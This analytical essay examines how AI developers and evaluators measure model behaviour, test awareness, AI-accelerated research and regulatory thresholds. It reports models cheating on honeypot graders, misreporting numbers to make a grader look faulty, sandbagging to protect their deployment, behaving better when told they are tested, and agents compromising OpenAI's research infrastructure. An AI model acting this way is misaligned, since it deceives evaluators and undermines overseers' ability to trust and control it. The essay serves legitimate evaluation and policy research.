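Two days after the release, an outside researcher tried to measure the effect directly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot, an environment designed to tempt a model into cheating. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2. In some runs, the prompt began with a line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour.

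| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line announcing the test barely changed Fable 5.1's behaviour but cut Fable 5.2's cheating by about four-fifths. Fable 5.2 cheated 23 percentage points less often than Fable 5.1 without the line and 46 points less often with it, so announcing the test doubled Anthropic's apparent progress. Even Fable 5.2's 34% rate without the line may underestimate its cheating in ordinary use, since the model might have suspected a test without being told.

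These results are tentative, as peralice stresses. In a couple of days of work, peralice tried only one of the prompt changes from an earlier post, picked as the most "telling". An explicit announcement is also a cruder signal than the clues a model usually gets. Still, the experiment shows that an outsider can measure the effect by adding one line to the prompt, and Anthropic could run the same comparison over its whole audit.

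On an unfinished benchmark of similar environments, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. When the grader marked an attempt as cheating, the model's explanation almost misled peralice as well, because it made the grader look faulty. A closer look at the code showed that the model had misreported the numbers its solution used. It also cheated on an ordinary coding task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. peralice thinks that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, and that the large improvement is limited to a particular kind of honeypot.

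### GPT-5.5 and deliberate underperformance

A model could also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test, which is called sandbagging. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for this by giving it reason to believe that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or make it unlearn what it knew. According to OpenAI, the model still scored 100% on both versions of one test and 99.6% on another.

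Apollo then read the model's reasoning. In 52% of the samples from the sandbagging scenarios, it found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised an alignment test, but it found none in the comparison samples. The model therefore seems to have recognised the test from the scenario itself. This is hard to avoid, because Apollo can't test for sandbagging without giving the model some reason to do it.

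The other 48% of samples, which showed little or no sign of awareness, are better evidence than the headline suggests. GPT-5.5 answered almost every question correctly, so it must have done well on these samples too. Suspicion of being tested can't explain that result, unless the model had the suspicion and didn't write it down. OpenAI could have reported the accuracy alone, but it also reported the 52% and warned against reading too much into the accuracy.

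Other models have done worse on similar tests. The LessWrong post *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo found more written awareness of being tested in Meta's Muse Spark than in any model it had examined before. Muse Spark called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots" but still acted covertly and underperformed on purpose to protect its deployment, so recognising a test evidently doesn't guarantee good behaviour in it. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #194* that OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks, so evaluators can't assume that GPT-5.5's clean record extends to its successors.

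### Measurements that don't rely on the model's account

Apollo's 52% has the same weakness as Google's count of hacking terms, because both depend on what the model writes. If a future model scored 20% on Apollo's measure, it might recognise fewer tests or merely mention them less. Researchers at OpenAI study "metagaming", in which a model reasons about the oversight or feedback behind a scenario, and warn that such reasoning may not stay legible in the chain of thought during training.

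Developers can't easily avoid the problem by removing test awareness from the training data. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a project on training models not to scheme in which researchers filtered out every example that contained test awareness. Awareness still increased over a short training run. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 ended up with about as much written test awareness as Claude Sonnet 4.5, despite a different training procedure.

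The project also tested how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. The model took more covert actions when the researchers removed test-aware passages from its reasoning, and fewer when they inserted such passages. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves. However, editing the text may leave the model's internal recognition of the test intact, in which case the experiment would understate the effect.

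A test that changes the prompt does not depend on the model's written reasoning. *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examined 32,000 runs of six models. Whether a prompt looked like a test or like real use predicted changes in refusals more reliably than mentions of testing in the reasoning did. The results are correlational and cover only refusals, but a developer who searched only the reasoning would have missed much of the pattern.

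Which second measurement is useful depends on what the model might stop showing. For reward hacking, evaluators can inspect the finished code, as Google and peralice did. For test awareness, they can compare behaviour with and without cues that reveal the test, and check internal readouts for signs that the model recognises the test without saying so. Neither approach gives the true rate of misbehaviour in real use, but if two measures disagree, evaluators know that at least one of them needs investigation.

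A second measurement stays useful only while developers don't use it in training. If Google penalised the solution features that exposed the silent hacks, the model could learn hacks without those features, which would be another case of Goodhart's law. Developers therefore need at least one check that never affects the reward, and that separation is easier to trust when someone else runs the check. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to its models' reasoning since GPT-5, but only a developer can normally inspect a closed model's internal activity. Models can also come to recognise outside tests, as Muse Spark did when it named Apollo and METR in its reasoning.

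## AI-accelerated research: three developers and three measures

In autumn 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each reported how much AI was speeding up their own research. If models help build better models, progress could outpace the people who test the new models and write rules for them. Developers can study the speed-up through records of real work, so they rely less on staged tests that a model might recognise. But nearly all of those records are private, and each company chose which ones to turn into a number. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, added its own estimate.

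| Who measured | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research tasks that agents finished unaided, among those that would take a person two to four hours | 46% in October, 23% in March |
| Google DeepMind | Growth of an internal index of model capability | Steady, so no significant speed-up |
| Google DeepMind | Code changes that needed a person to steer or contribute | About 88% |
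| Anthropic, in August | Pace of progress compared with the pace before AI helped much | Less than double |
| METR, on Anthropic | Growth of a capability index since October 2025, compared with earlier growth | About double |

All five results could be true of the same company.

### OpenAI counts finished tasks

OpenAI described its method in September in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). An AI classifier judges whether each task that research staff gave to coding agents succeeded. OpenAI groups the tasks by how long they would probably take a person, similar to METR's time horizon, and calculates a success rate for each group. It excludes tasks with uncertain outcomes and data points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

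The 46% comes from a November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), and is an average over very different kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

An average like this can rise without any agent getting better. If research consisted only of those two kinds of task, in equal numbers, the overall success rate would be 52%. If monitoring then grew to 80% of the tasks, the rate would rise to 68%. In September OpenAI reported that monitoring was among the uses that had grown most since January, though it measured this in tokens, not tasks. Improvement in the agents may still account for most of the rise from 23% to 46%, and publishing the success rate for each kind of work in both months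 would show how much.

Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and they learn over time which ones an agent can handle. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the 46% covers delegated tasks. The figure also excludes tasks with unclear outcomes. If agents succeed at 35 of 100 tasks, fail at 41 and leave 24 unclear, the reported rate is 35 out of 76, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 59%.

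The same measure can miss a real acceleration. If researchers respond to better agents by giving them harder tasks, the success rate may stay flat while the agents do more. Counting only unaided work also leaves out cases where an agent saves someone three hours but needs one hint. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, so including assisted work would have more than doubled the success rate for those tasks.

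Neither version measures the speed of research. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and by the November report the figure was $2,400. Udinmwen puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day. Agents may be finishing more tasks partly because OpenAI spends more on each. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI pointed out that its computing power had grown a lot too.

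Bottlenecks can also limit how much additional code and experiments speed up research. In a LessWrong discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa, one reader considered a team that spends half its time on coding, where every piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work. Even if coding became instant, the team could at most double its useful output, because the other work would then take up all its time. OpenAI accepts the general point and expects overall progress to be slower than its activity figures suggest.

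### Google DeepMind looks for a bend in a line

Google DeepMind scores successive models on an internal index and checks whether the scores are rising faster than before. In its October safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google concluded that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

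This approach has a big advantage over counting tasks because it measures what the research produces, so busywork can't raise the result. But it is slow, because a change in slope shows up only after several new models, and random variation between models can hide it until then. Saturated benchmarks could also flatten the line while research was speeding up. The explanation for Argon's score is also hard to check from outside. More computing power can put a model above the trend, but to rule out a contribution from AI, Google would need an estimate of how well Argon would have scored with the extra computing power alone.

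A straight line doesn't show that AI is contributing little, either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, warns that keeping progress at its current pace may require more automation. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a company could automate half its research and still see a straight line, where without the automation it would have seen the line bend downwards.

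The index can also give a false alarm. Its slope would rise if Google bought chips faster or tuned its models to the benchmarks in the index, even if Google's researchers had no help from AI.

Google's other figure, the 88% of code changes that needed a person, measures how often people are involved. Suppose an engineer used to spend a day on each change and now spends ten minutes correcting an agent's draft. The work is far faster, but every change still needs a person. Conversely, if 88 of 100 changes need a person and agents then add 100 trivial changes by themselves, the share drops to 44% although nobody works any faster. It would also drop if staff stopped reading what they approved.

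Six weeks after the report, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). This doesn't strictly contradict the October finding. AI could account for much of the progress while the pace stays the same, or the pace could have picked up since Google collected its data. But the October finding, published in a safety report, leaves a very different impression from Kavukcuoglu's statement, which he made to explain a commercial success.

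### Why much faster researchers produce slightly faster progress

Distinguishing researchers' speed from the speed of progress helps explain the gap between OpenAI's busy agents and Google's straight line. METR's Cotra, who took no part in the assessment of Anthropic, explains how the two speeds are related in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

Models improve because developers train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. AI assistance mainly speeds up the search for methods. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so working faster helps them only up to a point. In the simple model Cotra uses, labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and methods then improve in proportion to the square root of the researchers' speed. If computing power and better methods each contributed half of past progress,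 and growth in computing power doesn't change, then

overall pace = (1 + √*k*) / 2

where *k* is the number of times faster that researchers work.

| Researchers' speed (*k*) | Pace of finding better methods | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 times | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

A company whose researchers started working three times as fast would surely notice the change in its offices, but might easily miss it on a chart of its index. If the index normally rises by 15 points a year, the company's models would be less than 3 points above the old trend after six months of faster work.

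The table also shows how much faster researchers would need to work to double the pace of progress. Cotra estimates about four to nine times as fast at first, and perhaps ten times as fast to sustain the doubling, because the easiest ideas would run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to these figures.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks. In a May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey on the use of models provided little evidence about overall risk. Its reasons included the small sample, the framing of the questions and its earlier finding that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. The square root is also a modelling assumption, and if experiments limit progress more than researchers' work does, researchers would have to be much faster to produce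 the same doubling.

### Just under two, or about two

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

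In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI assistance had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production software. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says it was less confident than before because its best task-based tests had saturated.

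METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private text, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

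METR was right about the wording, because "less than two" describes 1.1 as well as 1.97, and only someone with the private version could tell how close the company was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

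METR's own estimate, published on the same day in November, relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared growth on this index since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025. The answer depends on which models go into the comparison and what shape of trend the analyst expects:

| Method | Recent growth compared with earlier growth |
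|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| A one-off jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, then a steeper line | 1.63 times, after the jump |

The first three rows come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and the last comes from *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), which replots METR's chart. METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been greater than its own index showed, which would make the recent change smaller, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

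METR was also able to include models that Anthropic hadn't released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that these models make it hard to defend the view that Mythos was a single jump and the pace otherwise hasn't changed, which one could still argue from public models alone. Including them also raised the estimate to 1.9, from 1.7 in a recent Anthropic system card. An outsider who tests only public models, as Kinniment and colleagues did for METR's later update, has less evidence.

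No version of this estimate can show whether Anthropic's true figure is above or below two. Read loosely as odds, the main interval implies roughly a 40% chance that it was above two, assuming the method is sound. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was probably about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Work that is hard to score may have sped up less.

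### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

The index can't show why progress sped up. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

If progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. Whether that crosses Anthropic's threshold depends on how strictly one reads the second condition. It does on Cotra's reading, because overall progress has doubled and AI is the main reason.

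A rival explanation is that Anthropic may have gotten the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year later than OpenAI did. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak then to explain the change. Anthropic showed no such change in 2024 but had one of similar size in late 2025.

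This is the best objection to METR's conclusion, because it offers a known cause that has produced an effect of the right size before. METR also thinks something other than AI assistance contributed in late 2025, so the disagreement is about what has kept the pace high since. A one-off change in training methods should eventually stop producing extra gains, though OpenAI's faster pace apparently lasted well beyond the change that started it. METR has reasons for attributing the present pace to AI, but the public can't examine them because Anthropic had them removed.

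### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR's access was unusually broad. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They still did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

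According to METR, Anthropic said it had redacted most of the key evidence to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a good reason, because evidence about what makes research faster would help competitors speed up their own, which is the risk METR was studying. But it also means that the case for redacting evidence gets stronger as the evidence gets more convincing.

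Readers therefore saw the benchmark index but not other evidence on which METR's conclusions depended heavily. That evidence might not convince everyone, since METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. But METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table showing readers which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

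METR had worked under weaker terms weeks earlier. On October 20 it published a review of another section of the August report, on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic could veto that review or redact any part of it. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR did make minor changes after feedback from Anthropic, including improvements to its methodology.

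An unused veto is better than a used one, but it still weakens the published record. If a developer vetoed one review in five, the four published reviews could all truthfully state that nobody had redacted anything. The October review was also lightweight. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the risk report, because they started before Anthropic announced closer access in *An update on independent evaluators*. They expected future work to have different terms.

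The November statement on redactions lists only a right to remove non-public information. This is a clear improvement on a veto, and on METR's review of the February report on automated research. That review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, notes that Anthropic relied substantially on evidence it didn't publish, and that the reviewers had not assessed whether leaving it out was appropriate.

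### A threshold met by expectation

Developers' safety policies attach duties to these measurements. Automated AI research is among the three dangers that appear most often in such policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Developers typically promise that if they approach a threshold, they will protect their models better against theft and add safeguards before release. Most policies also include conditions for halting development. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release at the "High" level, and even during development at the "Critical" level.

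The choice of measure therefore decides when the duties begin. A rule that took effect when researchers' speed doubled would already apply to the company whose researchers work three times as fast, but a rule that took effect when overall progress doubled would not, because the company's progress is only 1.4 times as fast. In its May review, METR criticised Anthropic for a similar gap. In the February argument, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it.

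In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic first said that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, five days after METR's assessment, it said it had met the threshold. It based this claim on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

Anthropic's policy applies the threshold whether the company has observed the doubling or only expects it. This is sensible because measured growth lags behind events by months, and a company that waited for a clear change in the trend would act late. But the grounds Anthropic cites affect when the threshold appears to have been crossed. If Anthropic had said that it observed the doubling, people would naturally have asked when it began, and METR considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. By relying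 on expectation, Anthropic could accept the threshold in November without conceding that it had missed it in the summer.

Nothing published shows that Anthropic chose the wording for that reason. It had given METR the private figures that made the August wording look too reassuring, and in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly named AI's growing role in building AI as a leading concern. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was grateful that Anthropic had included so much alarming information in the August report when it didn't have to. A company may also have mixed interests in the result, because faster research appeals to investors but brings duties that take money and time. The forecasting review says that, across the field, much of the evidence comes from people at laboratories with incentives to emphasise AI's contribution.

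The duties are also meant to address more than speed. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) want developers to track whether AI speeds up dangerous abilities more than safety work, and whether people can still oversee the research. Their proposed metrics include how researchers spend their time, how much of the research budget goes on capital instead of labour, and how often AI systems subvert their developers' controls. OpenAI's November report covers researchers' time and compares the cost of agents with the cost of staff. On subversion, its September report describes an incident in which agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure. On July 20, after discovering the compromise, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions.

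OpenAI also measured how a later set of restrictions affected its research. In August it confined its Astra model to more secure environments because of early evidence that the model had critical hacking ability. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. But researchers offset about 85% of that drop by moving capacity to other models, so the total barely changed. A regulator shown only the 59% figure would think the restrictions had sharply slowed OpenAI's research.

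## What laws and public institutes require to be measured

Anthropic wrote its own threshold for AI-accelerated research, chose how to measure it and announced when the company had met that threshold. Lawmakers could take any of those choices away, but so far they have mostly decided which dangers the law covers and which companies must look for them, and have left developers to choose the tests and thresholds.

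### Who chooses under each law

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet those duties. The code is voluntary, and developers can show compliance by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026.

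Three American states have passed similar laws. California's came first, and GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces its text. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopts most of the same definitions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that lawmakers delayed its enforcement until January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes further by requiring a yearly outside audit, and Illinois is the first state to do so, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

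| Choice | EU code | California and New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | The code names four, and developers must look for others | The law names three | The law names the same three |
| Tests | Developer, to a "state-of-the-art" standard | Developer | Developer |
| Thresholds | Developer, but they must be measurable | Developer | Developer |
| Outside checks | Developer picks independent evaluators, with exceptions | Developer describes how it uses outsiders | Developer also hires a yearly auditor |

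The state laws cover only catastrophic risks, meaning those in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A fraud that cost a million people $500 each would total $500 million, half the damage threshold, even if a court treated it as one incident. The laws also exclude information that people can easily find elsewhere, which makes marginal risk part of the legal definition.

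The EU code's four hazards are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. The code's examples include risks to public mental health, so GPT-4o's flattery might have qualified, though it would fall outside all three state laws. But under the code, a systemic risk must also be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, so a developer could argue that flattery doesn't qualify because weaker models flatter people too.

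None of these laws names a benchmark, but the EU code sets standards for the tests developers choose. Their testing must elicit a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, reduce the risk that the model underperforms on purpose, and include an open-ended search for unexpected behaviour. The state laws only require large developers to describe their approach and publish summaries of their assessments and the results.

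The code also requires much of what Reed and colleagues found missing from model reports in 2025. A developer must report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and say under what foreseeable conditions its case for release would no longer hold. These reports go to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The developer has to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. These rules make selective reporting to the regulator riskier, but people who read only what is published may not notice any difference.

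### Enforcing a threshold that the company wrote

In all three states, a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own safety framework. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the rule covers. New York allows up to $3 million for repeat violations.

This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to keep them vague. Suppose one company promises extra safeguards once a model scores 30% on a virology test, and another promises them once a model gives "meaningful" help to a weapons maker. Both models score 35%, and neither company acts. A prosecutor can easily show that the first company broke its promise, but the second can argue that its model's help wasn't "meaningful". Developers can still weaken a threshold, but they must publish and justify any material change to their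 frameworks within 30 days.

The EU code partly closes this gap. It requires developers to define measurable tiers of risk for each of the four named hazards, including at least one tier that the model has not reached, and to allow a margin for errors such as weak elicitation. Developers still choose where to set the tiers, and may describe the risk itself with a word such as "moderate".

Starting in 2028, Illinois also requires developers to have an auditor. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to unredacted material and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The developer then publishes a redacted version of the report.

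These rules protect the audit's independence but don't cover the choice of metric. If the company with the 30% threshold had set it at 90%, an auditor could still confirm that it had followed its framework. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls and may recommend improvements, but the law doesn't require the auditor to assess whether the threshold makes sense. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should be able to define metrics themselves rather than validate the company's choices. It also calls for standard terms that stop companies from choosing whichever auditor is most favourable. Illinois forbids paying for a good result, but a company can still replace a strict auditor the following year.

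Outside evaluators test models under the EU code, but a developer can go without them if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. It can also skip them for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one, within a negligible margin, on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities. A low score therefore saves the developer work, so it has a reason not to try very hard on those tests. The code guards against this by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks, a safety margin, and no other reason to think the model is more dangerous.

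Some evaluators also get the right to publish. Developers that follow the code must give independent researchers free access to their most capable released models for testing, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. METR had weaker rights when it reviewed part of Anthropic's August report, because the review was subject to a veto.

### Computing power and revenue as measures of danger

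These duties apply only to the models and companies that each law covers. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The three states' laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and reserve most duties for developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

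These triggers are metrics too. Computing power stands in for dangerous ability, and revenue for the means to pay for safety work. A common approximation for the computing power is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 300 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, takes about 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU would presume that it carries systemic risk, while the states would not count it as a frontier model at all. Four hypothetical developers show how the triggers combine:

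| Developer | Training operations | Last year's revenue | EU presumption | Full state duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established company, very large model | 3 × 10²⁶ | $10 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Well-funded newcomer, very large model | 3 × 10²⁶ | None | Yes | No |
| Established company, efficient model | 5 × 10²⁵ | $10 billion | Yes | No |
| Small firm, specialised biology model | 10²⁴ | $20 million | No | No |

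The newcomer must still report serious incidents and publish basic facts about its model, such as the languages it supports. But it doesn't have to publish a safety framework or the results of its risk assessments, however dangerous its model is. None of the rules in the table apply to the biology firm, although a narrow model might help a weapons maker more than a chatbot would.

A developer can estimate how much computing power a model will need before training starts, which is a great advantage over testing for dangerous abilities. The developer also can't lower the figure by testing badly. But outsiders have trouble checking it because usually only the developer and its data-centre operator know the total.

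The link between computing power and ability also weakens over time. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and better methods cut the computing power needed to a third each year. A developer could produce the same ability below the states' line after one year and below the EU's after three. Meanwhile, cheaper chips push ordinary models over both lines. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU code assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cite estimates that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and they urge the Commission to update the line or consider measures of ability.

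Training compute totals also leave out the computing power a model uses once it is running, although models did better at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks when they had a larger token budget. The state laws do count the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which closes one loophole.

Revenue is easier to check, at least for companies that publish accounts, and a revenue threshold spares small firms the paperwork. Earlier drafts of New York's bill used training costs, for example $100 million, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. After negotiation, lawmakers switched to revenue, which brought the bill closer to California's. A training-cost threshold would have covered the newcomer in the table, but if the price of computing halved, the same training run might fall below it.

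To keep its definitions current, California requires its Department of Technology to review them every year from January 2027 and recommend changes. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the definitions cover them and whether outsiders can verify this. The legislature would have to make any changes itself.

### Persuasion: on the EU's list and off OpenAI's

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tracks and what it must do when a model reaches a threshold. The first version, from December 2023, covered cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. OpenAI could not release a model that still rated "high" in any category after safeguards. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o as borderline "medium" for persuasion and "low" for the other three.

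In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories tracked under its Preparedness Framework. METR's comparison of safety policies lists three tracked categories in Version 2 of the framework: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Version 2 limited tracking to risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations.

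This change is defensible because political manipulation depends heavily on who runs a campaign and how widely it spreads, and a test of the model alone can't measure either. A slow change in public opinion also fits poorly with a framework built around sudden catastrophes. But investigations find people who misuse a model after its release. They don't show whether the next model is more persuasive than the last, and they can't block a launch. The change also removed a possible obstacle to release in the category where GPT-4o had rated highest, though no published evidence shows that OpenAI made it for that reason.

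Three months later, the EU code listed harmful manipulation among the hazards that every signatory must assess. The code describes it as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or among powerful decision-makers, with particular emphasis on influence that people can't detect. OpenAI signed the code, so it must test for a hazard that its own framework no longer tracks and define measurable tiers for it. It can give the results to the AI Office without publishing them in full. The American state laws don't list persuasion, so they don't require OpenAI to assess this hazard.

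Of the 12 developer policies in METR's December 2025 comparison, only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's listed manipulation or persuasion. Anthropic's policy did not at the time, but the company's September 2026 system card reported results against a threshold for harmful manipulation.

The EU's wording leaves developers a lot of room to decide what to measure. In its *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025), EPD, an organisation that promotes democracy, welcomed the explicit mention of manipulation but found it too vague to capture risks to elections and civic participation. One developer could test whether its model changes people's opinions on taxes, another could test whether its model can trick a finance director, and both could report on "harmful manipulation".

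Evidence published since then has weakened the case for leaving persuasion untracked. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Evaluators can therefore compare AI systems with skilled human persuaders, and can measure what an audience does as well as what it says. The study came out 14 months after OpenAI's decision, so OpenAI could not have taken it into account. Donations also don't show how much a covert campaign could change an election, which is closer to what the EU code describes. Still, a company that tracked only the three remaining categories could release a far more persuasive model without crossing any threshold.

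### When the evaluator is a government

Public institutes don't sell AI models, but the governments that fund them often want a particular answer. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, to evaluate Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points and for censorship. That September, CAISI published its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, which compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones:

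| Property | CAISI's headline finding |
|---|---|
| Ability | The best American model led on almost every benchmark |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance |
| Hijacking of agents | DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions |
| Jailbreaking | The same model complied with 94% of malicious requests, against 8% for American models |
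| Chinese state narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading ones |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, presented the report as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Eric Hartford, who develops open models, criticized the report in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) for giving no evidence of backdoors or spyware. This is a fair objection to Lutnick's conclusion but a weaker one to the report's results, because a model can be easy to jailbreak without containing spyware.

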